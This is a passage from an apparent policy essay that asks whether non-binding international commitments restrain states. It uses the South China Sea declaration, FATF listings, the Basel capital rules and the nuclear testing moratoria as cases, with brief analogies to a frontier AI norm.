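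If the earlier record is a guide, members will comply well with the payment rules but argue for longer over data flows, because some governments want to keep information within their borders. The AI rules should cause little trouble. No ASEAN member has companies training frontier models, so following the rules would not require any government to give up a system it would otherwise have built.

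## Did the 2002 declaration restrain anyone in the South China Sea?

The declaration that ASEAN's members signed with China in Phnom Penh on 4 November 2002 had to restrain a great power, unlike the promises they had made to one another. China claims nearly all of the South China Sea, including waters that Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam also claim. ASEAN had wanted a binding code of conduct and China had not, so they settled for a statement of principles. A voluntary limit on frontier AI would face a similar difficulty, since a powerful state would have to forgo something that it wants and that others can't easily stop it from taking.

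### What the parties undertook

The firmest promises in ASEAN's *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea* concern force and occupation. The parties undertake to resolve their territorial disputes by peaceful means, "without resorting to the threat or use of force", and to exercise self-restraint in activities that would complicate or escalate disputes. The one example the text gives of such activities is inhabiting islands, reefs, shoals and other features that were then uninhabited. Under the looser provisions, states notify one another of joint military exercises "on a voluntary basis", may cooperate on matters such as rescue at sea, and agree to work by consensus towards a code of conduct.

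The negotiators left out most of what anyone would need to judge whether a party was complying. Vietnam wanted the text to cover the Paracel Islands, which China has controlled entirely since 1974, but China refused, so the declaration doesn't specify an area. It also doesn't list the features that were uninhabited in 2002, define inhabiting, or mention construction. The parties promised regular consultations on how they were observing the declaration but appointed no outside monitor and agreed on no penalties.

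When the Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013, China argued that this broke international law because the two countries had already agreed, in the declaration and other documents, to settle their disputes by negotiation. The arbitrators rejected that argument, holding that the declaration was a political agreement that its parties had not intended to be binding (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility*, 2015).

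### Empty reefs and occupied ones

Five governments (China, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam) hold nearly 70 disputed features, according to the *Island Tracker* of the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington think-tank project that studies satellite images and ship movements. There seems to be no clear case since 2002 of any of them putting a permanent garrison on an empty feature in the Spratly Islands, in the south of the sea. The doubtful cases are minor. NDTV's *In Satellite Pics, Proof Of China's Fresh Land Grab* described images showing physical changes at unoccupied Sandy Cay between 2009 and 2021. In April 2025 Chinese and then Philippine personnel landed on the cay and displayed their flags, but neither side stayed.

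The declaration's one specific promise, not to occupy uninhabited features, has mostly held, at least literally. But it probably required little restraint. The claimants had taken most of the useful features by the end of the 1990s, and the last clear wave of occupations ended in 1999, when Malaysia took two reefs. Taiwan, which is not a party to the declaration, has not garrisoned a new feature since 2002 either.

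The claimants have instead enlarged what they already held. From late 2013 China dredged sand onto seven Spratly reefs and built long runways on three of them. It had occupied six of the seven since 1988 and Mischief Reef, the largest, since the mid-1990s. According to AMTI's *Scaling Up* (2025), China had created more than 3,500 acres of land in the Spratlys by March 2025.

China then paused large-scale dredging from 2017 until October 2025, when it resumed at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, the site of a small Chinese outpost. AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* (2026) reports about 1,490 acres of new land there by March 2026. Vietnam called the work illegal.

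Vietnam has done much the same thing in the Spratlys since 2021. By the spring of 2026 it had created about 2,771 acres of land there, according to AMTI's *Keeping Score* (2026), which is nearly four-fifths of China's Spratly total. China's total including the Paracels is about 5,460 acres, or 22 square kilometres. Vietnam complains about Chinese construction and has more reason than most governments to want the declaration to work, yet it has acted as though the promise of self-restraint allows it to build harbours and an airstrip on reefs it already occupies. Once one claimant had read the clause that way, the others would have put themselves at a disadvantage by reading it more strictly.

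### Control without a garrison

Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reef around a lagoon about 120 nautical miles west of the main Philippine island of Luzon, was the most valuable feature left to take in 2002. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen in the lagoon, but Chinese government ships stopped it. The Chinese ships stayed after the Philippine vessels left two months later, and China has controlled access ever since. ASEAN's foreign ministers met that July but could not agree on whether to mention the shoal, and for the first time in the group's history they issued no joint communiqué.

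Nobody lives on Scarborough Shoal, so China has not inhabited it in the ordinary sense, but a ring of its coast guard ships keeps Filipino fishermen out about as well as a garrison would. The negotiators had huts on stilts in mind when they wrote the declaration's rule against inhabiting empty features, so states could get around it by using ships.

The pressure there has grown. AMTI's *Occupational Risk?* (2026) counted 933 days of patrol by individual Chinese coast guard ships in the first half of 2026, against 1,099 in all of 2025 and 516 in 2024. Chinese and Philippine government ships confronted one another on 19 days a month, up from 12 in the period to May 2025 covered by AMTI's *Holding the Line*. Across the whole sea, *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up* (Su Mon and Buenaventura, 2026) recorded three deliberate collisions, 16 confrontations involving actions such as boarding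 or firing water cannon, and 56 cases of harassment between January 2025 and late May 2026. The worst recent injury came in June 2024 at Second Thomas Shoal, where a Filipino sailor lost a thumb when Chinese coast guards stopped a resupply mission. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel. China says its conduct has been lawful and professional.

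China came closest to breaking the rule on occupation in May 2026, when Philippine authorities found a six-metre-square floating platform inside the lagoon at Scarborough. Antonio Carpio, a former Philippine Supreme Court justice, told reporters that a platform there amounted to occupation. The *Quarterly Situation Report* (2026) from the Philippine publication WPS Dispatch reported his view that it could be a precursor to a breach of the 2002 declaration. China called the platform a temporary research facility and removed it on 17 June. That day, its foreign ministry spokesman defended the research as an exercise of China's sovereign rights (quoted in Centre for International Law, *SCS News No.153*, 2026). He conceded nothing to the declaration, and China might have removed the platform anyway, since it had called it temporary.

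Set against the wording, the main kinds of conduct look like this:

| Conduct | Closest wording | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Garrisoning an empty feature | Named as something to refrain from | Clear, but no well-documented Spratly case |
| Water cannon, ramming and boarding | No threat or use of force | Strong case, though China calls it law enforcement |
| Controlling Scarborough with ships | Self-restraint | Arguable, since nobody lives there |
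| Enlarging occupied reefs | Self-restraint | Arguable, and both China and Vietnam do it |
| Holding joint exercises without notice | Voluntary notification | None |

The declaration forbids the threat or use of force but only discourages activities that would complicate or escalate disputes. China has expanded mostly through activities in the second category, which it can always claim do not escalate disputes. Its use of water cannon is harder to justify, and shows that even a fairly clear promise can fail when the stronger party wants something badly enough.

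### An award that was binding

The declaration's lack of legal force may not explain all this, because the same dispute also produced a legally binding ruling. China and the Philippines are both parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party take certain disputes to arbitration even if the other refuses to appear. China refused, arguing that the case was really about sovereignty over islands, which the Convention doesn't cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006. The arbitrators rejected both arguments.

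The arbitral tribunal's unanimous award of July 2016 was final and binding. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016), the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line". It also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen out of Scarborough Shoal and built an artificial island in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, where only the Philippines may authorise one. China had aggravated the dispute, too, by building on such a large scale during the case. States can argue about whether island building shows a lack of self-restraint under the declaration, but the tribunal could rule that this island was illegal.

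China rejected the award and kept the island. The Convention provides no body to enforce such rulings, and China could veto any attempt to do so in the UN Security Council. Filipino boats did return to the waters around Scarborough in October 2016, in line with one part of the award, but China seems to have used access as a reward. The boats returned just after President Rodrigo Duterte had visited Beijing and played the ruling down, and China tightened its control again after his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., took office in 2022 and began citing the award. If the ruling had changed China's conduct, access should have been easiest when Manila was pressing the ruling hardest.

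The award did strengthen the Philippines' case with other governments, and it may have helped Manila attract the military partners it has gained since. But it influenced third parties, and a clear non-binding text might have won similar support from them.

### Twenty-four years towards a code

The parties to the declaration said they would work towards a code of conduct. Formal consultations on one began only in 2013, and in 2018 China's premier set a target of three years, which the negotiators missed. In 2023 they set a new three-year target.

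The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, held nine rounds of talks but missed that deadline. On 15 November its foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced provisional agreement on about 80 per cent of the draft's paragraphs. The share had been about half before the year began, according to Galaura (2026), in *No South China Sea code under PH's ASEAN chairship*. Like ASEAN's economic scorecard, this figure counts every paragraph equally, and negotiators usually settle the easy ones first. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, reported that legal force and geographical scope were still open. The 2002 negotiators had avoided both questions. Negotiators resolved only one major issue in 2026, the relationship between the two texts, by deciding to build the code on the declaration.

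Lazaro thought the talks needed another five or six months, which leaves them to Singapore, the next chair. Collin Koh, a security analyst in Singapore, told AsiaOne's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026) that one obstacle is disagreement among ASEAN's own members about the area the code should cover. Another, according to Su Mon and Buenaventura, is that China wants to bar joint military exercises with countries outside the region. The Philippines would have to give up its exercises with the United States, Japan and Australia, which it relies on more than anything else, in return for promises from China, which has not kept its previous ones.

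Two days after Lazaro's announcement, Marcos said that ASEAN and China had a "tacit agreement" to go on following the 2002 declaration until everyone signed the code, according to Reuters' *ASEAN, China committed to follow South China Sea declaration* (2026). China conceded nothing by reaffirming the declaration, since it doesn't accept that it has broken it.

### Did the declaration keep the peace?

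Defenders of the declaration can argue that its purpose was to keep governments talking and stop quarrels at sea from becoming battles, not to settle who owns what. This argument has some merit. Chinese and South Vietnamese forces fought over the Paracels in 1974, and in 1988 a clash with China at Johnson South Reef killed 64 Vietnamese. Nothing on that scale has happened since 2002. In 2005 the state oil companies of China, the Philippines and Vietnam agreed to survey part of the sea together, although the arrangement lapsed three years later amid controversy in Manila. China and ASEAN have also kept meeting through the island building, the arbitration and the clashes of recent years.

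The big battles in the South China Sea had stopped 14 years before the declaration was signed, so their absence since then is weak evidence that it restrained anyone. If it deserved credit, there should also be some sign that states behave more calmly while they are talking. However, in the first half of 2026, during the most intensive negotiations yet, Chinese patrols at Scarborough Shoal averaged about 1.7 times the previous year's daily level. They might have been heavier still without the talks, but nobody outside Beijing can check, because the records that might show a Chinese official shelving a plan on account of the declaration are closed.

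China has built no permanent structure at Scarborough Shoal, though it has the dredgers and has controlled the shoal for 14 years. This restraint matches the declaration's text and plausibly goes against China's interest, so it is the best candidate in the South China Sea for conduct the declaration constrained. But the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and President Obama reportedly warned Xi Jinping in 2016 against building on the shoal. Su Mon and Buenaventura think the treaty plays a significant part in keeping the peace, as does China's wish to avoid a war that would interfere with its plans for Taiwan. WPS Dispatch noted that China was most restrained towards Philippine fisheries missions in February and April 2026, when allied navies were exercising nearby, though two such months could easily be a coincidence. The treaty can't be the whole explanation, since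 China has also refrained from attacking Vietnam's new islands, and Vietnam has no such ally.

The declaration may still have helped by singling out the occupation of empty features. Because of that wording, a Chinese garrison at Scarborough would be harder to pass off as routine than another patrol, and Carpio could cite the 2002 text to raise the alarm about a platform the size of a large room. On this reading, the declaration identifies which step would be serious, and American power makes that step risky. This is plausible, but no Chinese document confirms it.

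The best-documented case of restraint is that of the Philippines, a weaker claimant than China. In October 2014 it suspended repairs to its airstrip on Thitu Island, which it has occupied since the 1970s. Its foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, said Manila wanted to keep the moral high ground while arbitrators considered its case and while it was calling on all claimants to stop building. China was by then enlarging seven reefs. The following year, Manila announced that it would resume the repairs. The lawsuit probably mattered more than the declaration, but the episode fits a concern about the new code that the political scientist Aries Arugay raised with Cepeda: a weak text could constrain the Philippines and other claimants without doing much to restrain China.

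## Why do governments follow non-binding financial rules?

China could set the 2002 declaration aside because its neighbours could not penalise it heavily enough to prevent that. In finance, foreign banks can make it expensive for most governments to ignore a rule, even one without legal force. Well over a hundred countries have written two sets of non-binding standards into national law, one on money laundering and one on how much capital banks must have.

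The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the money laundering standards. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to stop criminals from disguising their proceeds as honest income, and its members added terrorist financing to its work after the September 2001 attacks. FATF has about forty members and no founding treaty, and its forty recommendations are not legally binding.

### From a recommendation to the grey list

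The recommendations set out in detail what a country's laws should contain. A government should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to find out who their customers are and what those customers do, and set up an office to receive reports of suspicious payments. Roughly once a decade, each country undergoes a mutual evaluation, in which a team of experts from other countries and organisations reads its laws, visits it, and gives it one of four grades on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. Since 2013 the teams have also graded results, such as whether prosecutors win convictions.

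Too many failing grades lead to a special review. In the round that began in 2013, twenty failing grades out of forty were enough. The government then normally had a year to improve before FATF's members considered listing it.

Countries on FATF's grey list are under increased monitoring and have committed to fix their weaknesses by agreed deadlines (FATF, 2026). A country leaves the list after it completes its action plan and inspectors visit to confirm the changes. The black list is for countries with serious weaknesses, and FATF calls on other governments to protect themselves against them. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on it as of October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asked for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on business with Myanmar.

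FATF's members decide by consensus which countries to list. In ASEAN, consensus protects the government at fault, but most countries at risk of an FATF listing are not FATF members. They belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the standards, and have no vote of their own on a listing. FATF also applies consensus loosely, so one objection doesn't normally stop a decision. In February 2018, the United States and its allies proposed grey-listing Pakistan, and China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected. China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections within days, and FATF added Pakistan to the grey list that June. Pakistan left the list in 2022, after completing 34 tasks.

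### How banks turn a list into a penalty

Banks react to a grey-listing even though it doesn't require them to do anything. The political scientist Julia Morse explains why in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022).

Regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers. In a talk about the book, Morse put these fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks must therefore examine risky customers more closely, but the rules don't specify which customers are risky. A customer's country is easy to check, and FATF supplies a ready-made assessment of it, which regulators encourage banks to use. After the October 2026 update, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies.

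Banks may then delay payments to and from a listed country, charge more for them, or stop dealing with its banks. This hurts exporters and families who receive money from abroad. The country's own banks start lobbying their government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. Morse found that in the Philippines, foreign bank lending dropped sharply when FATF threatened to move the country to a worse category, and the companies that handle migrants' remittances pushed for new laws.

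Researchers disagree about the size of this penalty. Morse estimated, from quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, that FATF listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14 per cent. But gaps in the data left only ten countries in that calculation. When other researchers restored the missing countries, the estimated drop shrank to two or three per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. They also interviewed people who help banks check customers, and found that the FATF list has little weight in banks' decisions because banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual clients.

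Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a larger effect. They thought many earlier studies had used data too coarse to show the effect and had missed banks that adjusted before the formal listing. They compared money flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and ran a separate analysis that selected its controls from a large set of economic variables. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned.

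A government that expects the penalty may change its laws whether or not the penalty would have come. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and campaigners have used the threat of economic harm to pressure governments, and governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. Officials might eventually notice if the threat were mostly empty, but the greylist has existed since 2010 and governments still hurry to get off it.

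### What the list changed

Morse's main evidence concerns laws against terrorist financing. In September 2001, a binding UN Security Council resolution required every state to make such financing a crime. Many governments responded with laws that had large gaps, and in 2009 only about twenty countries had strong ones. FATF published the first version of its current list in February 2010, and about six years later more than a hundred countries had strong laws. The binding resolution had produced little for eight years until a non-binding list created consequences for ignoring it, though the resolution may have made the new laws easier to justify at home.

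Morse compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law. After sixty months, nearly all listed countries had one, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having one. She estimated that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most moved fastest, which fits her explanation.

FATF doesn't list countries at random, so this isn't an experiment. But the selection effect that weakens many studies of treaties runs the other way here, because FATF lists governments that have done too little. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Some of the later difference is catching up, since countries with the weakest laws had the most to change, and some may be due to the advice that came with their action plans. Still, it seems unlikely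 that governments that had neglected the subject for years would have overtaken the others so quickly without the list. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some countries on it.

### Laws that nobody applies

It is much easier for a government to pass a law than to enforce it against its own banks. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. But leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, files leaked from a law firm, exposed routine violations around the world.

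Such leaks come from particular firms and may not be typical. For a more systematic test, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted anonymous companies and wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies. Mentioning the FATF's standards in some of the messages did not make firms significantly more likely to ask for the identity documents the standards require. Firms in wealthy countries were among the least compliant.

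The laws' effect on crime is harder to establish. Morse found fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after countries adopted comprehensive laws, but cautioned that a government worried about terrorism is probably taking other measures against it too. No good data exist on how much money criminals launder. FATF's members have tried to close the gap between law and practice by giving more weight to results in the current evaluation round. Each country receives a list of improvements to make within three years.

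Listing changed what legislatures did far more than what banks and police did. Evaluators in Paris can read a statute themselves, but they have to rely on the government they are evaluating for much of their information about banks and police.

### Capital rules from a committee without authority

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its members make decisions by consensus, and its charter states that these have no legal force. It is best known for its rules on capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The first Basel accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted for risk.

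From the start, governments followed the Basel capital rules partly to keep their banks' access to foreign markets. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but the banks feared that Japanese rivals with less capital would undercut them. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed a standard between themselves and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Few large banks could give up business in both New York and London. Japan soon agreed terms with them, and the whole Basel Committee had a draft by the end of the year. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the accord, although the committee had written it for its own members' international banks. Investors and foreign supervisors had come to expect a capital ratio of 8 per cent as a sign of soundness.

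Since 2012, teams of supervisors have compared each member's rules with the Basel text and published a grade. Some governments corrected their rules during the assessment. But in 2014, assessors judged the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because EU law exempted banks from a capital charge on some derivatives. The EU kept the exemption, and its banks did not lose access to New York. Investors look at a bank's published capital ratio, and few ask whether the rules behind it match the Basel text.

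### When Washington hesitated

In December 2017, the committee agreed the final part of Basel III, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. Large banks often calculate risk with their own models, which tend to produce lower capital requirements than the standard formula. The new rules limit this reduction by setting a floor at 72.5 per cent of the formula's figure. If the formula gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives €60 billion, the bank would eventually have to use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, its capital requirement would be €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion.

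Members were to apply the Basel rules from 2022, but moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. In July 2023, American regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by 19 per cent, according to *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal differed significantly from the Basel text, and that opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors defeated it. In March 2026 the regulators proposed a new package that Roland reported would cut the largest banks' requirements by a net 4.8 per cent, a figure that includes changes to other capital rules. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that she expected a final vote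 that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Rules on trading risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Took effect in January 2025, with temporary concessions | The Commission postponed them twice, to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Regulators postponed them repeatedly, to January 2027 | Regulators planned to delay the part on banks' own models to 2028 |
| United States | Regulators dropped the 2023 proposal and issued a lighter one in 2026 | The new proposal awaited a final vote |

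European and British officials said openly that they were watching Washington. When the Bank of England announced its delay in January 2025, it said this would leave time for American plans to become clearer. The European Commission wanted European banks to compete with American ones on equal terms. Canada had applied most of the package in 2023, but in February 2025 its regulator suspended further increases in the floor.

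This is close to what the enforcement school would predict. Each government hesitated to impose costs on its own banks that American rivals would escape, and none could credibly threaten to shut the largest American banks out of its market. But most of the European rules stayed in force, and American regulators still wanted a version of the common standard, though a less demanding one, nearly nine years after the committee agreed it. The episode is also an imperfect test of lost interest, because the 2023 proposal would have required more than many American officials had ever supported.

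### The parts that do the work

Precise rules matter in both regimes because outsiders must be able to recognise a breach. A supervisor can check a capital ratio, and an evaluator can check whether a criminal code covers terrorist financing. By contrast, the parties to the South China Sea declaration still disagree about what self-restraint means.

Precise rules and outside assessment were not enough by themselves to make governments comply. FATF relied mostly on peer review in its first decade, and few countries outside its membership took much notice. In 2000 and 2001, its members publicly listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by 2006 all of them had changed their laws enough to be removed from the list. The EU's bad grade from the Basel assessors shows the same weakness, since no investor or foreign regulator acted on it.

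Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) only have to agree on a list of countries that fall short of its standards, not on who will punish them. Banks then limit their business with those countries to protect themselves, without negotiating over each case. Banks do this because they fear regulators in the United States and Europe, and because most international payments in dollars pass through banks in New York. A norm on frontier AI would need some equivalent of access to dollar payments.

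Governments can't fully control a punishment that private firms carry out. FATF has asked banks to assess customers individually rather than cut off whole countries. Morse reports that banks still leave small markets because the profit there doesn't cover the cost of checking customers. The losses Lagarda and Verastegui found after delisting may have the same cause, since a bank has to pay to rebuild a relationship it has closed.

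### Who is exposed and who escapes

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Angola, Bolivia, Haiti, Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco, Nepal and Vietnam. None was a G20 country. In October, FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo from the list and warned Vietnam about its slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

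Larger states can also face pressure from FATF. Türkiye and South Africa, both members of FATF and the G20, have each spent time on the grey list. In 2000, FATF threatened to suspend Austria, which then abolished its anonymous savings accounts. But no G7 country has been on the grey list, even though, as Morse points out, a small share of criminal money in the American financial system could outweigh everything that passes through a small, weakly regulated one.

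FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible grade on company ownership because people could set up American companies without telling the authorities who owned them. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Foreign banks can't treat the United States as too risky to deal with, so a FATF listing would have little effect even if the other members agreed to one.

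Russia has also avoided the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, and confirmed in June 2026 that the suspension still stood. Ukraine has repeatedly asked members to blacklist Russia, without success. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* argues that members have let their own interests influence what should be a technical process.

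The pressure also fails on countries that are already isolated. Iran and North Korea were under heavy sanctions when the current list began, so they had less to lose. Myanmar's generals, who ignored ASEAN's demands, haven't satisfied FATF either. The list works best on countries that depend on foreign banks but are not important enough for those banks to need them.

Many of those countries are poor, and critics object that these poorer countries had little say in writing the rules and bear the highest cost. Morse asks why a country such as Fiji, with little financial crime, should have to adopt the same laws as a major financial centre. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, which can charge what it likes, and Nauru and Vanuatu for a time had none willing to serve them. Basel III's capital costs also contributed to the banks' withdrawal, so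 FATF isn't solely responsible. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows after a grey-listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

FATF's members accepted part of this criticism. In October 2024, they decided to concentrate future reviews on their own members, other high-income countries and those with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The UN's least developed countries will no longer be a priority unless they pose a significant risk. The change applies to the new round of evaluations, which will take years to complete. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were still on the grey list in June 2026.

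## Have rival powers kept non-binding limits on arms and cyber operations?

The FATF list has little influence over the largest powers. The United States, Russia and China are also the states whose restraint matters most in arms control, and two of them lead in frontier AI. Since 1987 they have made several promises about weapons and espionage without a treaty in force. No higher authority could enforce these promises, so each state had to monitor its rivals and decide how to respond.

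The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual review of other countries' conduct, uses the word "violation" only for binding agreements and "adherence" for non-binding political commitments. The department considers much the same evidence for both.

### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion. All five governments signed it and have declared moratoria on testing since. But the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. According to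 Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Russian officials blame the United States for the delay.

The nuclear testing moratoria have some legal backing. Rusten (2026) points out in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that a state that has signed the test-ban treaty has a legal duty not to act against its object and purpose, even before ratifying. However, no court or inspectorate can enforce that duty, and a signatory that has not ratified could end it by announcing that it no longer intends to.

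The signatories did build a network to detect nuclear tests, run by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). They pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive traces. The network can identify an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and the CTBTO says the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

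Smaller explosions are harder to identify, partly because a state can muffle one by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences in which the best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40. China tested in granite and similar rock at Lop Nur, so a 400-tonne explosion there might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Seismologists with recordings of earlier explosions at the same site may still detect something that small, but they may not be able to tell what it was. On-site inspectors would have a better chance, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

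Since 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have definitely tested nuclear weapons, and none of them had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In *The CTBT at 30*, a speech from October 2026, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball counted 188 signatures and no state openly in breach.

The United States has given up little by keeping its promise not to test. It carried out more than half of the 2,000-odd nuclear explosions in history, and Rusten notes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that they see no need for more. Russia also has long experience and good simulations. China stopped after 45 tests and is now expanding its arsenal at an unprecedented pace, so Rusten thinks it has much more to gain from new tests than the other two. If China has in fact refrained from testing, its restraint is therefore the strongest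 evidence of the three that a non-binding limit can constrain a state.

The American government says the moratoriums on nuclear testing have not held. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of holding a decoupled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He also said that Russia had broken its moratorium, but did not elaborate, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Ten months earlier, the public version of the State Department's review had reported no new problems with any country's moratorium, although some of its findings appear only in secret annexes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a flat denial by its ambassador in Vienna, who cited the CTBTO's first statement.

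The seismic evidence doesn't settle whether China cheated. The CTBTO's network recorded two events that day, 12 seconds apart and far too small for it to identify a cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. If China did cheat, it probably gained only a modest benefit, because the network limits hidden tests to less useful ones. The National Academies thought that tests under 100 tonnes were useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices, while a state wanting better designs for its main weapons would get more from tests of up to a kilotonne.

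Threats to test openly have been just as worrying. On 29 October 2025, days after Vladimir Putin had announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis". His energy secretary soon said this didn't include explosions. Putin told his military to prepare options, and his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. The same month the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the test ban treaty, which passed by 168 votes to one. By August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was warning that any test risked "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

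Nakamitsu's fear also largely explains why the moratoria have lasted. A state that tests can expect its rivals to follow, since they need nobody's permission, so its advantage would be brief. Downs and colleagues modelled this kind of punishment for tariffs. However, it depends on states agreeing about what has happened, and a government that believes its rival is already testing in secret may think it has little to lose by testing too.

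Better evidence would help, and some steps toward it need no treaty. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on technical checks at one another's old test sites, an idea that campaigners first raised in 2005 and some governments dismissed as premature. Rusten suggests using neutron counters, which could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), the two governments have also discussed a Chinese proposal for visits to each other's nuclear laboratories.

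### Cuts by announcement

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. These commitments, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were parallel statements with no signed agreement.

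Bush chose this form for speed. The Soviet Union had thousands of small warheads spread across republics that were about to become independent, and a treaty might have taken years. The Americans scrapped about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads and removed some 500 weapons from the fleet. Russia had brought the Soviet tactical warheads back to its own territory by mid-1992. Outside estimates of its tactical arsenal have since fallen from 15,000 or more to between 1,000 and 2,000, a reduction few treaties have matched.

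Nobody can check how fully Russia kept its side, because the two governments did not agree to inspections or to exchange figures. Other states could see that missile units had disbanded, but not what was in the storage bunkers. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not finished the cuts to its ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the cuts had been a gesture of goodwill and not an obligation, which could be true even if Rademaker was right. The State Department's 2025 review has no chapter on the initiatives.

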